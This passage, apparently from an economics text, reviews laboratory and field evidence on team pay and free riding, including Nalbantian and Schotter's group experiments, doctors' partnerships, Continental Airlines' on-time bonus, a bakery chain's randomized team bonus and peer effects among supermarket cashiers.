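Laboratory experiments can test the simplest version of the theory directly. Experimenters choose what effort costs and how it turns into output, so they know which effort levels are efficient. Researchers who study firms rarely know this and can usually measure only how much output changes when a firm changes its pay or its teams.

### Equal shares in the laboratory

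Nalbantian and Schotter (1997), in *Productivity Under Group Incentives*, tested several team pay schemes on 408 undergraduates at New York University. Most worked in anonymous groups of six. In each round, a student chose a number from 0 to 100, which stood for effort, and paid a cost equal to its square divided by 100. The computer added up the six numbers, added a random number between −40 and 40, and multiplied the result by 1.5 to get the group's revenue. Students saw their group's output but not one another's choices. Each group played 25 rounds under one pay scheme and then 25 under another.

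This is the additive team with an element of luck. An extra unit of effort brings in 1.5 on average, so the efficient effort is 75. Under equal shares, a student receives only 0.25 from each extra unit of their own effort, so the selfish choice is 12.5 whatever the others do. If all six members choose 12.5, the team reaches 31% of the maximum surplus.

Groups that began with equal shares chose an average of 35 in the first round and 19 in the 25th. If every student had chosen the average, the groups would have reached 71% of the best surplus at the start and 44% at the end. Free riding was substantial and grew, but it was still weaker than the theory predicts. Contributions in public goods experiments follow a similar path, typically starting at about half the efficient level and falling to about 11% of it, according to a review by John Ledyard that Nalbantian and Schotter cite.

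The students kept the same partners throughout, which might have helped them build cooperation. Their efforts still fell, so repetition alone did not stop free riding among people who could neither talk nor see who had contributed.

### Targets, contests and inspections

The other schemes included a group target, a contest between two teams, and random inspections of individuals.

| Scheme | What a student receives | Predicted effort | Result |
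|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | A sixth of revenue | 12.5 | 35 at first, 19 by round 25 |
| Group target | A sixth of revenue if output reaches 450, otherwise 1.125 | 75 | Output fell sharply after repeated failures |
| Competing teams | A sixth of the team's revenue, plus 60 for winning or minus 60 for losing | 75 | Higher average effort than under any target |
| Inspection, 70% chance | 112.5, or 18.75 if caught working below 75 | 75 | Median effort about 75 |
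| Inspection, 30% chance | The same | 0 | Median effort close to 0 once students had experience |

#### Why the group target failed

The group target is a version of Holmström's group bonus, with the experimenters as the outsider. They weren't trying to bribe anyone, so the outsider's temptation to make the team fail didn't affect the result.

Efficient effort is an equilibrium under this contract, but an unattractive one. If all six students choose 75, average output is exactly 450, and bad luck makes them miss the target half the time. After effort costs, each can expect only 3 or 4 points, compared with 17 in the inefficient equilibrium under equal shares. A student who does nothing is sure of 1.125. If the other five each chose 74 instead of 75, a student who kept working would expect to lose more than 4 points. Nalbantian and Schotter describe such an equilibrium as "vulnerable", because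 a colleague's slight mistake can cause those who keep working to lose by it.

Groups that moved from equal shares to a target started well. Allowing for past efforts, their members chose about 9 more units of effort in the first five rounds than members of groups under "gainsharing", in which a group's own past output sets the target. In the last five rounds, they chose about 17 fewer units than members of gainsharing groups whose past efforts and early rounds were similar. Output typically collapsed once a group had missed its target often enough.

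The experimenters had set a harsh target. With a target of 410, bad luck could not have made a fully working group miss it, each student would have earned about 56 points, and nobody would have gained by working less. But the harsh target can't be the whole explanation, because Nalbantian and Schotter also ran sessions without any luck, and groups with a target still did much worse than competing teams. Even when the efficient equilibrium is safe and well paid, each member has to believe that the others will choose it.

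#### Competition between teams

In the contest, the losing team pays the winning team, so the twelve students together always receive exactly the revenue they produce. Holmström's theorem doesn't rule out efficient effort here because the contract uses two measures of output, one for each team. The law firm's separate accounts for its two cities work the same way.

Competing teams put in more effort on average than groups under any of the targets, but still less than 75. Their results varied less from group to group than those of groups with the 450 target or gainsharing. The competing teams did not depend on each other's work, and Nalbantian and Schotter warn that competition could discourage cooperation between teams that do.

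#### Inspections and past experience

The inspections tested individual incentives, since they revealed a student's own effort. With a 70% chance of inspection, a shirker would expect 47 points and an honest worker 56. With a 30% chance, a shirker would expect 84. The students' choices largely followed these expected scores, although only 30 students took part. Those who faced the low chance first sometimes worked even though shirking had the higher expected score.

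Groups that had already shared revenue equally worked less hard under a target or a contest than groups that started with one. Under equal shares, however, students shirked regardless of how well their group had done before. This difference makes sense if experience affects what people expect of one another. Expectations matter when a scheme has several equilibria, but under equal shares the selfish choice is the same whatever one's colleagues do. A firm that replaces a failing pay scheme may therefore gain less from the new contract than a new firm would.

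### Other sharing rules and the weakest link

In *Team Incentives and Lower Ability Workers*, Freeman, Pan and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned people to three ways of dividing a team's pay: equally, according to each person's output, or all to the best performer. Some teams also had to reach a threshold. People under equal sharing were more productive than those in teams where the best performer took everything, and about as productive as those paid according to their own output.

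Equal sharing and individual pay produced similar results, which is hard to reconcile with the simple model's prediction that diluting a reward reduces effort. One possible reason is that people don't adjust their effort finely to small changes in pay during a short task. The contest may have performed poorly because weaker workers in a winner-takes-all team see no point in trying. Its poor performance doesn't contradict Nalbantian and Schotter's findings, because they studied competition between teams rather than within them.

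Weakest-link teams face a different risk: their members may all settle on low effort even though nobody gains by free riding. Nalbantian and Schotter point to experiments from 1990 and 1991 by John Van Huyck and colleagues, the first of which used a weakest-link game. Groups that had coordinated well in a safe game did not necessarily do so in a riskier one. This suggests that a team can't rely on past success at easy projects when the next one requires members to risk depending on each other.

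*The Impact of Team Incentives on Performance in Graduate School* (2022) reports two pilot trials with more than 250 graduate students in a mathematics class. Some study groups of three or four earned rewards based on their lowest performer, and others on their highest. The trials produced evidence that such rewards can affect test scores. But each student took a separate test, so the trials show how people respond when their reward depends on a colleague, not how they behave when the team's output is limited by its weakest member.

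### Doctors and lawyers who share their income

Medical groups are closer to the partnerships that Holmström had in mind. *Moral Hazard and Risk Spreading in Partnerships* (Gaynor and Gertler, 1995) used data on medical group practices, including the doctors' attitudes to risk, and found that doctors worked significantly less in practices that shared more of their revenue. An earlier version, *Moral Hazard in Partnerships* (1990), also found that reducing the size of a group significantly increased each doctor's productivity. Both results are in the direction the theory predicts.

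The doctors also had a reason to accept weaker incentives, because sharing revenue protects each of them against a bad year. Groups whose members disliked risk more shared more of their revenue. In the 1990 version, Gaynor and Gertler compared the most and least risk-averse doctors and estimated the premium for risk aversion at almost 11% of gross income. A partnership that shares widely may therefore be giving up some effort in return for insurance, and its output alone would understate how well it serves its members.

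The doctors chose their own practices, so selection could explain part of the difference. A doctor who likes to work long hours has good reason to join a small practice that pays for individual results. In another 1990 study, Gaynor and Mark Pauly used the doctors' tastes to separate the effect of pay from the effect of who chose which practice, as the blog Healthcare Economist explains. They still found that linking pay to productivity increased the quantity of services and that larger groups reduced it. This correction works only if those tastes affect output solely through the choice of practice, which is hard to verify. Quantity is also an imperfect measure of medical work, since an extra consultation may not help the patient.

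Team size may matter for another reason. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990) treat an employer who sees only joint output as running a statistical test for shirking, and conclude that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones. They find support in the Current Population Survey, a large survey of American households. Like the medical data, the survey data compare people who chose where to work.

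The evidence on law firms is less useful for this purpose. Legros cited 1985 findings that large firms were more profitable than small ones, but the large firms may also have had richer clients and more capable partners, so comparing their profits doesn't measure how much harder the same partners would work if they shared less.

### Firms that introduced team pay

#### A garment plant

Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan (2003), in *Team Incentives and Worker Heterogeneity*, followed a garment plant that switched over three years from paying workers for their own output to paying them for their group's output. In the additive model this would lower output, because each worker gets only a fraction of the value of an extra piece. Productivity instead rose by 14% on average.

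The plant changed its organisation as well as its pay. Team members can help one another and share what they know, so the 14% combines the gains from teamwork with any loss from free riding. The gains outweighed any loss, but the 14% doesn't measure the two separately.

The first teams to form improved the most, and the gains shrank as more workers joined. Perhaps the workers best suited to teams joined first, in which case the early gains would overstate what the whole workforce could achieve. Hamilton and colleagues also found that teams whose members differed more in ability were more productive. The additive model, in which a mixture of abilities has no special advantage, explains this less well than a model in which good workers teach or encourage slower ones.

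Workers may also choose different colleagues when pay changes. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2013), in *Team Incentives*, ran an experiment at a firm where workers formed their own teams. Publishing a ranking of the teams reduced average productivity by 14%, while adding a prize for the best team raised it by 24%. Under both schemes, workers became more likely to team up with people of similar ability instead of their friends. The ranking reduced productivity only in the least productive teams, and the prize raised it only in the most productive. Students in the laboratory contest couldn't choose different teammates, because the experimenters assigned the teams.

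#### Continental Airlines

In February 1995, Continental Airlines promised all 35,000 of its hourly employees a monthly bonus if the company as a whole ranked fifth or better among airlines for on-time arrivals. It paid each eligible employee $65 for that February, a total of $2.3 million, as Aviation Week's *Continental* reported.

The incentive for any one employee looks negligible. If a baggage handler's extra effort raises the chance of reaching the goal by one in ten thousand, employees gain an average of $230 in total, but the handler gains less than a cent. Yet Knez and Simester (2001), in *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines*, found that the scheme raised performance. They attribute this to the company's autonomous work groups, in which employees could monitor one another. Although the bonus depends on tens of thousands of other employees, a member of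 a small ground crew can easily see who is holding up a flight.

This explanation needs a reason why the bonus would lead employees to monitor each other, because a colleague who speaks up also gains less than a cent directly. The bonus might have worked partly by giving everyone a clear common goal, or by making lateness seem like letting colleagues down. It is hard to separate these effects from the effect of the money in Knez and Simester's results.

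The bonus was also part of a much larger rescue. Gordon Bethune had taken over in 1994, when the company was close to its third bankruptcy, and INSEAD's *Continental Airlines* (2009) describes his plan to improve punctuality and win over demotivated staff. Knez and Simester therefore compared airports where workers were eligible for the bonus with airports where they were not. That comparison removes the effect of changes that helped all airports equally, such as a better timetable, but not the effect of new managers or other measures aimed only at the airline's own employees.

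#### A bakery chain

Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem in *Team Incentives and Performance* by randomly choosing which shops of a German bakery chain would receive a team bonus. The chain had 193 shops and 1,300 employees. Some of its managers had expected free riding to make a team bonus useless.

According to the 2015 working paper, the bonus ran from April to June 2014 in 97 shops. A team that met its monthly sales target received €100, plus €50 for each percentage point above it, up to €300. The workers divided the money in proportion to their hours. Sales and the number of customers both rose by about 3%, and each dollar spent on bonuses produced $2.10 of extra operating profit. In July, the company extended the scheme to every shop, and the difference between the original 97 shops and the rest soon disappeared.

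An average shop sold €27,000 of goods a month, so 1% more sales added about €150 to its profit before wages and other running costs. Above the target, the team got €50 of that, or about €10 for each of its five or so eligible members. A worker who brought in the whole increase alone would have kept about a fifteenth of it. The 3% gain shows that even such a small share can raise sales. It isn't evidence against free riding, because the sales staff had previously received only fixed wages, and the theory predicts that a small share motivates more effort than none.

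Friebel and colleagues could rule out several other explanations. The company assigned workers to shops centrally, so better workers did not move to the shops with bonuses. Workers in the other shops rarely heard about the scheme, which makes it unlikely that resentment lowered their sales. The effect did not fade after the trial, as it might have if people had worked harder only to persuade the company to keep the scheme.

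The shops seem to have gained by working faster. Customers did not buy more per visit, and the effect was 5.5% in large towns but zero in villages. Town shops probably have busier peak hours and more rivals nearby, so a shorter queue wins more customers. Workers said they could help in quiet periods by making sandwiches for the next shift, and at busy times by having one person take the money while another handed over the bread.

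This kind of help makes efforts complements, and another result also suggests that they are. About 30% of the workers held small tax-free jobs and couldn't receive the bonus for tax reasons. In the half of the shops with the largest share of such workers, the bonus had no effect. The eligible workers there divided the same bonus among fewer people, so each had a stronger incentive than elsewhere. If efforts just added up, these workers should have responded at least somewhat. Their lack of response makes more sense if one person's fast work achieves little when the next person is slow. Friebel and colleagues also conclude that peer pressure was limited, since the eligible workers apparently failed to motivate the others. However, the company did not assign the tax-free jobs at random, and shops that rely on them may differ in other ways.

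Larger shops also responded more strongly, even after allowing for the size of the town. In the additive model, dividing the same bonus among more people weakens everyone's incentive. Complementarity could reverse this, because a larger team has more ways to help. But larger shops might also have responded more because they had more slack to remove.

### Cashiers who can see one another

Mas and Moretti (2009), in *Peers at Work*, measured spillovers between workers in a large supermarket chain. They had data on 394 cashiers in six stores over two years, including how many items each cashier scanned per second. The cashiers' pay hardly depended on how fast they worked.

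Mas and Moretti found that cashiers work faster alongside fast colleagues, even though efforts in this job are substitutes. Customers choose the shortest queue, so a fast cashier leaves less work for the rest, who could safely slow down. In the 2006 draft of their paper, a cashier worked 1.7% faster when the usual speed of the others on the shift was 10% higher. The draft also cites a laboratory experiment by Armin Falk and Andrea Ichino, who found a similar effect of 1.4%.

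Mas and Moretti compare the same cashier's speed at different times of day, as colleagues come and go every few minutes, so differences in ability between cashiers can't explain the result. The chain settled its shifts two weeks ahead, so managers had little scope to bring in fast cashiers just before a rush, when everyone works harder anyway. Mas and Moretti also checked that fast cashiers did not tend to arrive just before busy periods.

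#### Pressure or enthusiasm?

A fast colleague might inspire the others or make them afraid of looking lazy. Mas and Moretti could distinguish these explanations because they knew where each register stood and which way it faced, and a cashier can see a colleague without being seen. Inspiration should affect the cashiers who can see the fast worker, while social pressure should affect those the fast worker can see.

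Only the second group sped up. The effect was stronger at nearby registers and among cashiers who often worked together, as expected if people care more about the opinion of colleagues they will meet again. When any cashier arrived, fast or slow, social pressure made those in the newcomer's view work faster, while those outside it free rode by working slower.

These links form a one-way network in which the spillover is in private costs rather than joint output, because being watched makes slow work less comfortable. Faster scanning is therefore not a pure gain, since the cashiers bear the extra effort and perhaps some anxiety.

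Slow cashiers responded most, while fast cashiers lost little or no speed when they worked beside slow ones. In the 2006 draft, Mas and Moretti calculate that mixing fast and slow workers on each shift could save the chain about 124,000 hours of work a year, worth more than $2.5 million. They add that this might not raise profits, because cashiers value choosing their shifts and the chain might have to pay higher wages if it took that choice away.

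### Why free riding is often weaker than predicted

Part of the apparent contradiction comes from comparing different things. In an additive team of six, efficient effort is six times selfish effort. A gain of 3% in a bakery or 14% in a garment plant could still leave a huge loss, since nobody knows how much these teams would produce with efficient effort. Only the laboratory experiments measure the distance from efficiency, and the students in them ended up much closer to the selfish prediction than to the efficient one.

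In the first round, however, anonymous students who could not be punished chose almost three times the selfish effort. Some may have cared about the others or hoped to encourage them, and some may not yet have worked out what was in their own interest. The later decline fits both explanations, because people can lose patience with free riders or learn to free ride themselves.

Selection explains some of the differences between partnerships and may explain part of the garment plant's gains. It can't explain the bakery results or the changes in a cashier's speed during a single day.

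Repetition did not prevent the decline in the laboratory, but the students, unlike most colleagues, couldn't talk to each other or respond to individuals. Nalbantian and Schotter cite 1977 experiments by Robyn Dawes and colleagues in which communication had a dramatic effect on contributions to a public good. Mas and Moretti cite work by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in which people who could punish individual teammates punished free riders, which raised total output. The simple model does not predict that people will keep a promise that costs them money or pay to punish someone.

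**Monitoring by colleagues** has the most direct support, since the cashiers responded to who could see them. The bakery workers could see one another too, but those who stood to earn a bonus apparently couldn't get their ineligible colleagues to work harder. This is possibly because a slow cashier leaves extra customers to the others, which is easily seen as unfair, whereas a bakery worker without a bonus was only declining to help others earn one. If so, peer pressure can enforce a fair division of the work but may not make people work for a reward they don't share.

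Complementarity probably contributed in the bakeries, but we can't tell from the sales figures or the workers' accounts how close production was to the weakest-link case, in which free riding would disappear.

Separating these forces would require an experiment that varies both the sharing rule and the network. Nalbantian and Schotter varied the pay but hid every individual's effort. Friebel and colleagues introduced a bonus without changing who worked with whom. Mas and Moretti knew who could see whom, but their cashiers had no share in the store's output. These three studies therefore can't settle whether a team would gain by giving a larger share to its best-connected member, as the network models imply.
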